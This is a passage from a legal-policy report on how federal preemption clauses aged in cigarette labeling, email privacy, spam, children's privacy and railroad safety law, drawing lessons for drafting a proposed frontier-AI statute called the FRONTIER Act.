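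The Court observed that the companies had apparently never raised the clause as a defense before, although smokers had been suing them since the 1950s. A preemption clause can therefore gain much of its practical effect long after Congress writes it. The FRONTIER Act's phrase "substantive obligations" is closer to "requirement or prohibition" than to "statement". The Act's savings clause for general state laws should protect ordinary negligence suits. But the four justices in the middle also relied on the presumption against preemption, which the Court has since dropped for express clauses, so today's justices might interpret the same words more broadly.

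### Warnings that few people noticed

The four warnings then went unchanged for decades. In *Tobacco Products; Required Warnings for Cigarette Packages and Advertisements* (2020), the Food and Drug Administration cited considerable evidence that both smokers and nonsmokers largely failed to notice the warnings, and called them effectively "invisible".

The warnings' design was part of the problem. While Congress was considering a new law, the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an advocacy group, pointed out that the warnings appeared in small black-and-white print on the side of the pack. The group also argued that smokers had become so used to the style of the American labels that they no longer noticed them. By then, Canada and several other countries had adopted picture warnings.

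In 2007, a committee of the Institute of Medicine, an advisory body within the National Academies, published a broader assessment, *Ending the Tobacco Problem*. The committee judged the warnings inadequate even by the modest test of whether they helped smokers make an informed choice. It called them "woefully deficient" by public health criteria, as quoted in a fact sheet from the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids.

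The content of the four 1984 warnings had also become outdated. The Surgeon General's 2014 report added 11 health conditions to the more than 40 that scientists already attributed to smoking or secondhand smoke. The 11 warnings that the FDA later chose include ones about type 2 diabetes, bladder cancer and cataracts, which the 1984 warnings don't mention.

The evidence on whether people noticed the warnings is much stronger than the evidence on whether better warnings would have improved their health. The FDA's 2020 rule aimed only to improve public understanding, and the agency expressly disclaimed the goal of reducing smoking. It estimated that the rule would cost about $1.6 billion at a 3 percent discount rate, and that the benefits would equal the costs if the information on each pack were worth about one cent to the public. That is a small amount, but the agency did not measure whether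 the warnings would be worth that much.

### What the 2009 act changed

A large tobacco bill from Senator John McCain failed in Congress in the late 1990s. The bill that eventually passed had sponsors from both parties in both chambers by February 2007, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Tobacco Products* (2007). It became the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act in June 2009.

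The act listed nine new warnings, among them "Smoking can kill you", and directed the FDA to add color pictures of the harm smoking does. The words and pictures would fill the top half of the front and back of each pack and at least a fifth of each advertisement. The FDA could "adjust" the warnings' format, type size, pictures and text if it found that a change would improve public understanding of the risks.

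The preemption clause for packages in the U.S. Code also changed, and now begins with an exception for "additional or different statements" that federal health officials require under the act. States still may not add anything to a pack, but they gained some control over advertising. They may now restrict its time, place and manner but not its content, according to PolicyRisk's *§1334 Preemption*, a summary of the clause. For example, a state can keep cigarette advertisements away from certain places, but it cannot require a warning on them.

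In its report's chapter on federal and state powers, the Institute of Medicine's committee had urged Congress to regulate tobacco and let the states supplement the federal rules. Congress allowed this for the placement of advertisements but not for labels.

A provision about timing mattered more than any of this. The nine new warnings take effect only fifteen months after the FDA issues its picture regulations, as Tobacco Law Blog's *FDA Takes Cigarette Graphic Health Warnings Fight to Eleventh Circuit* (2025) explains. Congress had written the text of the warnings itself and needed no agency to finish it, but it tied them to a rule that the companies could challenge in court.

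### The picture warnings in court

The FDA issued its first rule requiring picture warnings in June 2011. It paired an image with each of the nine warnings and added a quitting hotline's number. Cigarette companies sued under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make a business carry a message. In 2012 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, struck the rule down because the FDA had not shown that the pictures would directly advance its goal of reducing smoking. That same year, another appeals court upheld the 2009 act on which the rule was based.

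The FDA did not propose a replacement until August 2019. Health groups led by the American Academy of Pediatrics sued over the delay in 2016, and a federal judge in Massachusetts eventually ordered the agency to finish. The FDA issued the final rule in March 2020, after conducting three qualitative and two quantitative studies to support it.

FDA had also changed the warnings, keeping only two of Congress's nine and writing nine of its own about less familiar harms, for a total of eleven. Its *Cigarette Labeling and Health Warning Requirements* still lists them, although none has taken effect.

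Companies challenged the new rule immediately, and in December 2022 a federal judge in Texas held that it violated the First Amendment. In March 2024 the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Texas, reversed that ruling because the warnings were "factual and uncontroversial", which makes them much easier to defend. Later that year the Supreme Court declined to review the Fifth Circuit's decision. The FDA planned to start enforcing the rule in December 2025.

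The companies could still challenge the rule under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how agencies make rules. In January 2025 the Texas judge postponed the rule again, this time finding that the FDA had probably exceeded its powers. Eight months later, a Georgia judge struck it down because the agency had not disclosed raw data from studies it relied on, according to Bloomberg Law's *FDA's Cigarette Labeling Regulations Vacated by Georgia Judge* (2025). The FDA appealed, and in April 2026 Philip Morris asked the appeals court to uphold the Georgia ruling, as Caulder reported in *Philip Morris Urges 11th Circ. To Affirm FDA Rule Toss* (2026).

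On August 18, 2026, the Fifth Circuit upheld the postponement in the Texas case, *R J Reynolds Tobacco Company v. Food & Drug Administration* (2026). The decision depended on the FDA's power to revise the warnings. Congress had required each pack to carry "one of the following labels" and listed nine, which the judges considered a closed list. They reasoned that the power to "adjust" the text did not allow the agency to add warnings, because to adjust something is to modify what already exists, "not to conjure something new".

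The FDA also relied on the preemption clause's exception for "additional or different statements". The judges said the exception protects only federal warnings that some other provision authorizes. The Georgia judge had accepted the FDA's argument, so the courts disagree. The August ruling is preliminary and does not decide whether the agency may rewrite Congress's nine warnings without adding to them, although the Texas judge thought it probably could not.

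Two of the FDA's choices made the rule easier to attack. Keeping to nine warnings would have avoided the argument that succeeded in August, and publishing its study data would have removed the basis of the Georgia ruling. Still, the case is a warning about relying on an agency's power to revise a list, which is one of the main ways to keep an AI standard current. Congress gave the FDA that power, and when the agency used it ambitiously, judges read the word "adjust" narrowly. A court that reads "adjust" so strictly is very unlikely to read "increase" as a power to lower the FRONTIER Act's thresholds.

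Cigarette packs still carry the four text warnings from 1984, and picture warnings are not expected for the foreseeable future, according to Regulatory Oversight's *Fifth Circuit Affirms Postponement of FDA's Cigarette Graphic Health Warning Rule* (2026). None of the four says that smoking can kill, a warning the FTC had wanted on every pack by January 1965.

### How much of the delay came from preemption

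The 42 years since 1984 divide roughly as follows.

| Period | Length | Main obstacle to a new label |
|---|---|---|
| 1984–2009 | 25 years | Congress did not change the label, and no one else could |
| 2009–2011 | 2 years | The FDA was writing its first picture rule |
| 2011–2012 | 1 year | First Amendment litigation |
| 2012–2020 | 7½ years | The FDA was preparing a replacement |
| 2020–2024 | 4½ years | First Amendment litigation |
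| Since late 2024 | 2 years | Litigation over the FDA's powers and procedures |

First Amendment litigation directly accounts for five or six years of the delay. It also caused some of the FDA's slowness after 2012, because the agency had to do new research to satisfy the courts. If all of that period is attributed to litigation, the total is about 13 years, less than a third of the delay. Congress's inaction between 1984 and 2009 accounts for well over half.

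Preemption has no row in the table because it was in force throughout. Congress could still act, but when it did nothing, the whole country kept the old label. Preemption may also have lengthened the wait. Congress legislated in 1965 and again in 1969–70, when the FTC and several states were threatening the industry with rules of their own. After the 1969 act permanently closed off state action, the next new label took about 15 years and the one after that another 25. This fits the argument that a company safe from state regulation has little reason to want a new federal law, although Congress would have felt more pressure to act in the 1960s anyway, just after the Surgeon General's report.

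Nobody knows how many states would have required better labels if they had been free to. Some probably would have, since New York passed a cigarette law in 1965 and one chamber of California's legislature was willing to ban cigarette advertising. A state picture warning would have met the same First Amendment challenge as the FDA's, but a plain text warning would have had a better chance in court.

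Cigarette companies had a fair objection to state labels. They sell the same pack across the country, and each new label means redesigning packaging and retooling printing systems, so fifty sets of warnings would have multiplied their costs. The objection is weaker for an AI safety report, because a developer can supplement the report for one state without changing the model.

The clause applies only to packs, advertising and promotion, so states could still raise cigarette taxes and ban smoking in workplaces and restaurants. The outdated label did less harm than it would have if it had been the only protection.

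Congress could have limited the delay since 2009 by giving its nine text warnings a fixed starting date and letting the pictures follow whenever the FDA's rule survived in court. With the text as a backstop, packs would probably have carried "Smoking can kill you" for more than a decade. The FRONTIER Act has such a backstop for safety frameworks but not for the outside assessments of very large developers, so a lawsuit that blocked the licensing rules would delay those assessments for as long as it lasted.

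## Email, spam and children's privacy laws that aged

Laws on digital technology are a closer guide than cigarette labeling to what might happen to an AI statute, because digital technology changes much faster. Cigarettes changed little between 1965 and 2009, and the old label went out of date mainly because doctors learned more about smoking. Congress has written three digital laws with quite different structures. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 (ECPA), on government access to email and phone records, sets a floor that states can exceed, and no agency has the job of updating it. The CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 displaced most state laws on commercial email and gave the FTC only narrow power to revise the federal rules. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) bars only inconsistent state laws and lets the FTC rewrite much of what companies must do.

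### The 180-day email rule

In 1986 people usually downloaded their email to their own computers, and storage was expensive, so providers rarely kept messages for long. Congress wrote ECPA around that practice. Under the U.S. Code section *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, police need a warrant to make a provider hand over a message it has stored for 180 days or less. For an older message, they need only a subpoena or a court order based on "specific and articulable facts", which is easier to get than a warrant. A 2013 congressional report, available from the Federation of American Scientists, explains that the law presumes a user has abandoned an email after 180 days.

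That presumption made sense until storage became cheap. Google launched Gmail in 2004 with enough free space that users no longer had to delete anything, and people began keeping years of letters, photographs and bank statements on a company's servers. The statute's cutoff stayed the same while the share of people's correspondence past it grew from almost nothing to nearly all. The FRONTIER Act's compute threshold could fail in the same way.

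A court dealt with the problem before Congress did. In 2005, investigators used a subpoena and then a court order, but never a warrant, to get 27,740 of supplement seller Steven Warshak's emails from his provider, according to the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's *U.S. v. Warshak* (2010). In December 2010 the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee, ruled that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their email, so the government needs a warrant to make a provider hand over the contents of emails of any age, as ZwillGen's *Sixth Circuit Holds That Email is Protected by the Fourth Amendment* (2010) explains. The court held ECPA unconstitutional to the extent that it let the government get those contents without a warrant, according to EPIC's *Federal Appeals Court Finds A "Reasonable Expectation of Privacy" in Email* (2010).

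JURIST's *Federal appeals court rules valid search warrant required for e-mail search* (2010) reported that Warshak's conviction stood despite the ruling because the investigators had relied on the statute. An outdated law can therefore keep doing harm even in the case that exposes it. But the ruling had a large effect outside the Sixth Circuit. The Justice Department started getting warrants for email in all its criminal cases and made that its policy in 2013, and the biggest providers refused to hand over messages without one.

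Congress then tried to update the statute. The Email Privacy Act (*H.R. 699*) would have required investigators to get a warrant for any stored message, and the House passed it 419 to 0 in April 2016. In the Senate, the bill faced opposition from the Securities and Exchange Commission and other civil agencies, which investigate companies but cannot get warrants. Senator John Cornyn of Texas also wanted to add a provision giving the FBI easier access to records of people's online activity, and the sponsors withdrew the bill rather than accept it.

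The House passed the bill again in 2017. The House Rules Committee (2018) then published an amendment adding the same text to that year's defense bill. The House adopted the amendment, but Senate negotiators would not agree to it. In June 2026, with the 180-day rule still law after forty years, Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, and Suzan DelBene, a Washington Democrat, introduced the bill again, with an identical version in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *Bipartisan Bill Would Protect Archived Emails from Warrantless Searches*, 2026).

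The Sixth Circuit's ruling also covered only the contents of emails. Investigators can still get phone records, which show whom a person called and when, without going to a judge. Another bipartisan bill, the Subpoena Abuse Prevention Act, would change that, according to Gorge News Center's *Wyden, Lummis, Espaillat, Massie, Kelly, and Burlison Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026).

ECPA sets only minimum requirements for state police, so states could add stricter ones without waiting for Congress. In 2015 California passed a law requiring its state and local police to get a warrant for the contents of messages, records about those messages, location data and information stored on a person's phone. The law goes well beyond both ECPA and the Warshak ruling. Other states did not add stricter requirements. Delaware copied the 180-day line into its own statute, which is reproduced in the legal database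 CounselStack.

California's law doesn't bind the FBI, since a state cannot tell federal agents how to investigate. Californians therefore got full protection only from state and local police. A floor in an AI statute would not have this weakness, because the states would be regulating companies rather than federal agents.

### How CAN-SPAM replaced California's law

By 2003 more than thirty states had laws on spam. California's new one was among the toughest, because it made companies get a person's permission before emailing them advertisements and let recipients sue for up to $1,000 per message. President Bush signed CAN-SPAM on December 16, 2003, and the federal law took effect on January 1, 2004, the day California's would have.

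Under CAN-SPAM, a company can email anyone until that person asks it to stop, and then has ten business days to comply. It must use honest subject lines and sender information, give a postal address and offer a working way to opt out. Recipients can't sue, but federal agencies, state attorneys general and internet providers can.

FindLaw's *Congressional Cure-All For Consumers' Clogged Inboxes*, an article for businesses, called the California law "alarmingly broad" and attributed the federal act's strong industry support to preemption. Congress had passed the cigarette acts of the 1960s under similar pressure from the states.

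The federal spam law's preemption clause displaces any state law that "expressly regulates the use of electronic mail to send commercial messages", except where it prohibits "falsity or deception". States also keep their general laws on trespass, contracts, fraud and computer crime. In 2006 and 2009, two federal appeals courts read the deception exception narrowly and threw out suits over minor or technical inaccuracies. But the exception still matters. In 2025 the Washington Supreme Court ruled, in a case against the clothing chain Old Navy, that the state's email law covers false statements in subject lines, such as a claim that a sale is about to end when it isn't.

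A state can therefore punish a company for lying in an email, but it can't require the company to get permission before sending it. The FRONTIER Act would probably divide power over safety reports in a similar way, since a state could still use its general fraud laws against a developer that lied in its report.

The FTC had some power to keep CAN-SPAM current. It could change the ten-business-day deadline for honoring opt-out requests, add to the list of practices that bring higher penalties, and revise the definition of receipts and other routine messages that are exempt from most of the rules. It could not require a label such as "ADV" in subject lines or adopt California's rule that advertisers get permission first. The agency also used its power cautiously. In 2005 it proposed cutting the deadline to three business days but dropped the idea in 2008. In 2019, after a routine review that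 drew 92 comments, it voted 5 to 0 to leave the rule unchanged.

Most commenters wanted to keep the rule, so the FTC's decision to keep it is not proof of failure. Email providers had also dealt with much of the problem by building filters that kept most spam out of inboxes. In 2024 Google and Yahoo began requiring bulk senders to offer one-click unsubscribing and to honor requests within two days, much faster than the ten business days the FTC had kept.

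Inbox providers had both the power to block spam and a commercial reason to do it. No company seems to be in the same position with frontier AI. Cloud companies come closest, since many developers rent computers from them, but Google, Microsoft and Amazon also build their own AI models.

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 lets states pass stricter telemarketing laws, and many have, according to *Beyond CAN-SPAM*, a guide from CompliancePoint, a firm that sells compliance services. Some of those states would probably have passed stricter email laws too if Congress had let them.

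### Children's data and the age of 13

COPPA requires websites and apps aimed at children under 13, and others that know a user is under 13, to get a parent's consent before collecting the child's personal information. Congress defined that information to include names, addresses, phone numbers and any other identifier that the FTC determines would allow someone to contact a specific person.

That last item has kept the law relevant. In 1998 websites usually identified children by the names they typed in. A decade later, advertising companies could follow children across the internet without knowing their names. The FTC reopened its rule in 2010, several years ahead of schedule, and the new version took effect in July 2013. It added "persistent identifiers", such as the number that identifies a device on the internet, as well as photographs, recordings and precise locations. It also made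 advertising networks responsible when they knew they were collecting data through a children's site.

The FTC started the next revision in 2019 and finished it in January 2025. The revision added fingerprints, voiceprints and other biometric data to the data the rule covers, and it prohibited companies from keeping children's information indefinitely. Companies must now get separate consent from parents before disclosing a child's data to others for targeted advertising. The rule became fully enforceable in the first half of 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Making Sense of the Major Changes for Minors Online* (2026).

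The FTC could do all this because Congress left the list open-ended. The FDA lost in August because the judges considered its list of cigarette warnings closed. But even an open-ended list can be slow to update. The 2013 revision took about three years, and the 2025 revision took nearly six, longer than ChatGPT has existed.

The FTC can't change COPPA's age limit, because Congress wrote "under the age of 13" into the statute. Edward Markey, who worked on the law as a congressman, had wanted it to cover older children too. Now a senator, he has spent 15 years on an update, COPPA 2.0, which the Senate passed unanimously on March 5, 2026 (Broadband Breakfast, *Markey Criticizes FCC Rollbacks, Republican Opposition to Affordability Programs*, 2026).

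The House took a different route on June 29, voting 267 to 117 for the KIDS Act, which combines its own version of COPPA 2.0 with the Kids Online Safety Act and a dozen other measures. The bill would raise the age cutoff from 13 to 14 and give older teenagers some of the same protections (Bernard 2026, *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children's Online Safety Legislation Passes the House*). It would also ban targeted advertising to both groups, according to the *KIDS Act One Pager* from Rep. Guthrie's office.

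Combining the bills tied the age limit to a separate dispute over the Kids Online Safety Act. Senators want the act to impose a "duty of care", which would require platforms to take reasonable care to prevent certain harms to minors, but the House left it out. Senator Marsha Blackburn told a committee that the Senate "cannot and will not accept" the House version, as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Commerce Advances Kids' Online Safety Bills* (2026). On September 30 Senator Rand Paul blocked the Senate's own version because he objects to the duty of care, according to Biometric Update's *KOSA stalls in Senate as age assurance moves into online safety debate*. By late November neither chamber's children's bill had become law, so the cutoff is still 13, although both chambers have voted to extend protection to teenagers.

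States have covered much of this gap. The National Law Review counts 24 states with general consumer privacy laws, most of which include extra rules for teenagers. Alabama, Montana and New Hampshire require consent before a company knowingly uses the data of 13- to 15-year-olds for targeted advertising. Maryland and Vermont prohibit it for everyone under 18. But many state laws on minors face court challenges, so some of this protection may not last.

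### What "inconsistent" means

COPPA bars states from imposing liability that is "inconsistent with the treatment" of the same conduct under federal law. For years it was unclear what liability states could still impose, and the dispute reached a critical point over YouTube.

Families from several states sued Google under state privacy and unfair business practices laws, claiming that it had tracked young children watching cartoons and toy videos to target advertisements at them. The conduct they described also violated the FTC's 2013 rule on persistent identifiers. A federal judge in California dismissed the case because COPPA's scheme "does not leave room for state laws to impose additional liability", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *California District Court Tosses Kids Data Collection Suit*. The judge offered to let the families continue if they could find plaintiffs aged 13 to 16, whom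 COPPA doesn't cover, so on that interpretation young children were less able than teenagers to sue Google over tracking.

The Ninth Circuit reversed the decision. Judge M. Margaret McKeown (2023) wrote in *Jones v. Google* that state laws that "supplement" federal law or "require the same thing" are not inconsistent with it. She reasoned that Google's interpretation would have displaced every state claim protecting children's privacy online and made the word "inconsistent" redundant. The court asked the FTC for its view, and the agency sided with the families. Google agreed in 2025 to pay $30 million to settle.

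The ruling directly protects only state claims over conduct that COPPA already forbids. Its reasoning suggests that states can also demand more than COPPA does, and an Arkansas law that took effect in July 2026 may test that. The law bans most targeted advertising to children, with no clear way for a parent to consent, while the federal rule would allow it with parental consent.

An early version of the House's Kids Online Safety Act contained a broad preemption clause, which 40 state attorneys general opposed in a February letter (Singer, Stempson and colleagues, 2026, *40 State AGs Urge Congress to Adopt Senate KOSA Bill*). The version that passed in June displaces only state laws that conflict with it and expressly preserves those that offer "greater protection to minors".

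The Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026) gives examples of how that might work. A state probably could not bar gaming platforms from limiting users' spending, since the bill requires some limits for minors, but it might be able to give parents more controls than the bill does. Trahan's staff could borrow the "greater protection" language for the FRONTIER Act, though it works best where the meaning of that phrase is obvious, and for AI it sometimes won't be.

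### Why the three laws aged differently

| | ECPA | CAN-SPAM | COPPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room for states | They may restrict their own police further | Only laws against deception, and general laws | All laws that are not "inconsistent" |
| Agency power to update | None | Narrow | Broad, except for the age limit |
| Main change since enactment | Courts and the Justice Department now require warrants for email | Few changes to the federal rules | The FTC expanded the rule in 2013 and 2025 |
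| What is still outdated | The 180-day rule in the text, and access to phone records | The lack of any need for permission, at least by California's 2003 standard | The age limit of 13 |

Judges can't be expected to update an AI statute the way they updated ECPA. The Sixth Circuit could overrule Congress because the Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable government searches. The Constitution gives people no right to safe AI models, so a court has no comparable basis for ordering stricter audits or a lower compute threshold. In the Google case, the judges protected the states' role because Congress had written a clause that allowed it. The FRONTIER Act's ban on "new substantive obligations" would leave judges much less room to do the same.

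Industry interest explains a good deal about CAN-SPAM, since advertisers had what they wanted and no reason to reopen the law. It explains less about ECPA, because Google, Microsoft and other technology companies lobbied to update that law through the Email Privacy Act. Every House member who voted supported the bill, but it failed after investigators objected to it.

In March 2018, however, Congress changed another part of the same statute, weeks after the Supreme Court heard arguments over whether a warrant could reach emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. The CLOUD Act allowed warrants to reach such emails and set rules for resolving conflicts with foreign law. Both the Justice Department and Microsoft supported it. The two bills suggest that Congress can update a technology law quickly when no powerful group is opposed, but that even a unanimous House vote may not be enough when one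 is. An AI law that depends on Congress for updates would need similar agreement among developers, security agencies and safety advocates, which seems unlikely to come often.

Three cases can't show how much each of these factors matters, because the laws differ in too many ways and any one difference might explain the results. ECPA restricts the government, while the others restrict companies. Spam is mostly a nuisance, so there was less pressure to fix the spam law. Protecting children is popular with both parties, which may have encouraged the FTC to use its powers. Three other technology statutes might also have shown a different pattern.

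COPPA offers a cleaner comparison, because the same agency has enforced the same law against the same companies since 2000. The law's definition of personal information includes an open-ended item that lets the FTC expand it, and the agency has done so twice. The age limit, which Congress set itself, hasn't changed in 28 years, although members of Congress now largely agree that it is too low. Without the open-ended item, the definition would probably have stayed the same too.

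An agency won't necessarily use its power to change a rule. The FTC kept the ten-day period for spam, but it could at least have chosen to change it.

Congress faced this choice again in August 2026, when a Senate committee considered the Youth AI Privacy Act. The original bill directed the FTC to limit how long a chatbot could use a minor's personal data to shape its answers. The committee replaced that provision with a 30-day limit in the bill itself, which parents could extend. A fixed limit takes effect without years of rulemaking, and companies know what to expect. But if 30 days proves too long for the chatbots of 2030, the FTC will not be able to shorten it.

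## Railroad and ship rules that displace state law only once issued

The cigarette and spam laws displaced state law as soon as they took effect, even without federal agency rules. Congress instead chose coverage-triggered preemption for railroad safety, and more than fifty years of disputes over the word "covering" give a good idea of how it would work in an AI law.

### The railroad clause

The Federal Railroad Safety Act of 1970 gave the Secretary of Transportation broad power over railroad safety, which the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) exercises. Under the original preemption clause, reprinted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *CSX Transportation, Inc. v. Easterwood* (1993), safety rules should be nationally uniform "to the extent practicable", but a state may adopt or keep any railroad safety law until a federal rule covers the same subject.

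After that, a state may be stricter than the federal government only to deal with "an essentially local safety hazard". Even then, its law must be compatible with federal law and must not unduly burden interstate commerce.

Preemption therefore starts at a different time for each subject. The Federal Railroad Administration set maximum train speeds in 1971, and from then on states had little say over them. It had no rule on the size of train crews until 2024, so states could write their own for more than half a century.

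The exception for local hazards might help a state with a dangerous bend in the track, but it would be nearly useless in an AI law because a model that can help someone build a weapon is equally dangerous in every state.

### What counts as covering a subject

Thomas Easterwood died in 1988 when a CSX train hit his truck at a crossing in Cartersville, Georgia. His widow, Lizzie, sued the railroad for negligence under Georgia law, arguing that the train was going too fast and that the crossing lacked proper warning devices. CSX replied that federal rules covered both subjects.

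The Court agreed with CSX that a duty enforced through a negligence suit is a kind of state safety law, so a federal rule can displace it. But the Court set a fairly demanding test for displacement. The federal rule must do more than touch on the subject of the state law. It must "substantially subsume" that subject, which means dealing with essentially the same matters.

Easterwood lost her speed claim under that test. The federal limit for that class of track was 60 miles an hour, and she conceded that the train was traveling below it. The FRA may have set its speed limits mainly to prevent derailments, without considering drivers at crossings, but the Court considered the agency's purpose irrelevant. Two justices would have let the claim proceed.

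She won on the warning devices because no federal requirement applied to the crossing. Federal regulations required gates and flashing lights at some crossings improved with federal money, but officials had shelved the plan for this crossing and spent the money elsewhere.

The speed ruling should worry anyone drafting an AI law, because a rule written for one danger displaced state law on another. Suppose a federal rule required developers to report the theft of model weights. A court might decide that the rule covered all incident reporting, and that it therefore displaced state requirements to report incidents nobody had foreseen when the agency wrote it.

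Seven years later, a second crossing case showed that a weak federal standard can displace state law as completely as a strong one. Tennessee had used federal money to put up basic warning signs at 196 crossings in 11 western counties. Eddie Shanklin died in a collision at one of them, and a jury awarded his widow damages, partly because the railroad had failed to provide adequate warnings. In *Norfolk Southern Railway Co. v. Shanklin* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that part of her claim by seven votes to two. It held that once federal funds had helped pay for the signs, federal regulations covered the subject and state law could not require better warnings.

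Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting in *Shanklin*, pointed out that no federal or state authority had ever found the signs adequate, "as distinguished from being a bare minimum". She objected that the decision displaced state negligence law "with no substantive federal standard of conduct to fill the void", as quoted in Northern Nevada Business Weekly's *Supreme Court protects railroads against some crossings lawsuits*. Shanklin's widow could still pursue other claims, such as one over a failure to sound the horn in time.

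Justice Stephen Breyer shared some of Ginsburg's unease but voted with the majority. He noted that the government could solve the problem by amending its regulations to say that some federally funded signs were only a minimum and did not displace state law. An agency can therefore return power to the states by narrowing its own rule, but the railroad statute doesn't require it to, even if the rule is working badly.

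These cases also show that a coverage trigger gives an industry facing strict state laws good reason to ask for a federal rule soon, because the state laws remain in force until one is issued. Even a lenient federal rule would displace them. Congress could guard against this by letting states exceed any federal rule that the agency describes as a minimum. It could also specify that a rule covers only the particular dangers it addresses, although companies and states would then argue over where one danger ends and another begins.

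### The Minot derailment and the 2007 amendment

On January 18, 2002, a Canadian Pacific freight train derailed just outside Minot, North Dakota. Several tank cars ruptured and released anhydrous ammonia, a toxic gas used as fertilizer. The cloud killed one man and injured more than 300 people. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed the railroad's ineffective inspection and maintenance of the bars that join lengths of rail.

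Residents sued under state law, and in 2006 a federal judge in North Dakota dismissed one of the suits because FRA regulations covered track inspection, even though the residents had accused the railroad of breaking those regulations. On the judge's reading, a federal rule could prevent injured people from suing under state law even when the company had broken the rule.

Congress amended the clause in August 2007 and made the change retroactive to the day of the Minot derailment. The amendment protects state-law suits for damages when a railroad has violated a federal safety standard or failed to follow a plan or rule that federal regulations required it to write. It also protects suits based on state laws that the preemption clause still allows.

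The protection for suits over a company's own plan would fit frontier AI well. If the FRONTIER Act included similar language, someone harmed by a model could sue a developer that had broken its own safety framework, without having to argue about whether the suit amounted to a "new substantive obligation".

The 2007 amendment does much less about outdated rules. It helps people injured when a railroad breaks a federal standard, but a railroad that obeys an inadequate standard keeps its protection. Lizzie Easterwood would still lose her claim about speed because the train was within the federal limit, even if growing traffic at crossings had made speeds that were safe in 1971 dangerous by 1988.

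### A decision not to regulate

Railroads have needed fewer people on each train as technology has improved. Crews shrank from about five in the 1960s to two in the 1990s, and some railroads have since begun running trains with one, according to the Eleventh Circuit's *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026). In July 2013 a crude-oil train with a one-person crew derailed in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, and the explosions and fires killed 47 people. The Federal Railroad Administration asked an advisory committee to study crew size, but the committee's working group, which included railroads and unions, couldn't agree. In March 2016 the agency proposed a rule requiring at least two people on most trains.

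Three years later the FRA withdrew the proposal, although 1,545 of nearly 1,600 public comments had supported some requirement for more than one crew member. It concluded that its accident data did not show one-person crews to be less safe.

The withdrawal should have left the subject to the states, nine of which had laws on crew size. Instead, the FRA announced that it intended to "negatively preempt any state laws concerning that subject matter". It argued that a deliberate federal decision not to regulate covers the subject as fully as a rule would. The argument had some support in a 1978 Supreme Court case about oil tankers, in which the Court said that an agency's choice not to use its full authority can displace state law if it amounts to a ruling that no regulation is appropriate.

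If the courts had accepted this, the FRA would have created a national ceiling without setting any federal standard. California, Washington and Nevada sued, and in February 2021 the Ninth Circuit struck down the withdrawal order in *Transp. Div. of Int'l Ass'n-SMART v. FRA*. The court held that the order did not implicitly displace state safety laws and that the FRA's reasons for it were inadequate. It also ruled that the FRA had given the public no warning, because nobody reading a proposal for a two-person minimum would have expected a nationwide policy allowing one-person crews.

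Judge Morgan Christen would have decided the case on the lack of notice alone, so the federal appeals court's ruling on preemption had only two votes. The ruling also doesn't bind courts outside the western states. Trains, a railroad magazine, reported that the state crew laws remained in effect, but for 21 months the states had not known whether their laws would survive.

An AI law could easily lead to the same dispute. An Under Secretary who opposed outside assessments might issue a formal finding that they were unnecessary, and companies could then argue that the finding barred states from requiring them. Congress could prevent this by specifying that only a final rule imposing requirements on companies displaces state law.

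### The two-person rule

The FRA proposed a two-person rule again in July 2022 and issued it in April 2024. More than 98.5 percent of about 13,500 comments supported the new proposal. Reuters linked the rule to a union campaign and to scrutiny of railroad safety after the 2023 derailment in East Palestine, Ohio.

This time the FRA had issued a rule, and it said it expected the rule to displace state crew laws. A state that wanted two people on every freight train would have to accept the federal exceptions. Smaller railroads can run one-person trains that carry no hazardous materials after notifying the FRA and adopting certain safety rules. Those that had already run one-person trains for two years may continue, even with hazardous materials. The largest railroads need the FRA's approval, which requires them to submit a detailed risk assessment, go through 60 days of public comment and show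 that one person would be "as safe or safer than" two. Approved railroads must then send the agency safety data every year.

That test should let the rule keep up with technology better than a fixed crew size would. If automatic braking or remote monitoring makes a second crew member unnecessary, a railroad can prove it and run trains with one, without waiting for a new rule.

The rule has no similar way to adapt if trains become more dangerous. The FRA cited the growing length of the largest railroads' trains, some now nearly three miles long, as one reason for caution. If even longer trains turned out to need a crew of three, a state probably could not require one, and the FRA would have to write another rule. The FRONTIER Act's one-way thresholds have the same weakness.

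Six railroads and two trade groups challenged the crew rule, and the Eleventh Circuit rejected their case 2–1 on August 11, 2026. The majority gave the FRA wide discretion to decide when a safety rule is "necessary" and held that the agency could act without conclusive accident data. Judge Elizabeth Branch dissented. According to the National Taxpayers Union, which had filed a brief against the rule, she wrote that the FRA had to explain why it had changed its position since 2019 and noted that its cost estimate left out the extra labor.

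The railroads also argued that the FRA had taken too long. The railroad statute requires the agency to finish its safety proceedings within twelve months, and this one took about twenty from proposal to final rule. The court rejected that argument too, so the agency faced no consequence for missing the deadline.

In September the industry asked the full court to rehear the case (Curley, 2026, *Rail Industry Wants Full 11th Circ. To Review FRA Rule*). If the railroads eventually win and no other federal rule covers crew size, state laws should apply again, because the clause displaces them only while a federal rule is in place. The federal cigarette labeling law has no such limit, so states could not require their own warnings while the FDA's were delayed by litigation.

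The Association of American Railroads intervened in the 2019 case to urge the court to dismiss the unions' petition, then sued to overturn the 2024 rule. Either policy would have given railroads a single national standard on crew size, but in 2024 they objected to having to employ a second person. An industry that asks Congress for uniformity may care more about the content of the rule than about uniformity itself.

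The first Trump administration withdrew the two-person crew proposal in 2019, but the second successfully defended the two-person crew rule in 2026. A rail union, the Brotherhood of Locomotive Engineers and Trainmen (BLET), gave the second administration "full credit". An agency's decision to cover a subject can therefore depend on which groups the administration wants to please.

### Eight years without a gap on the water

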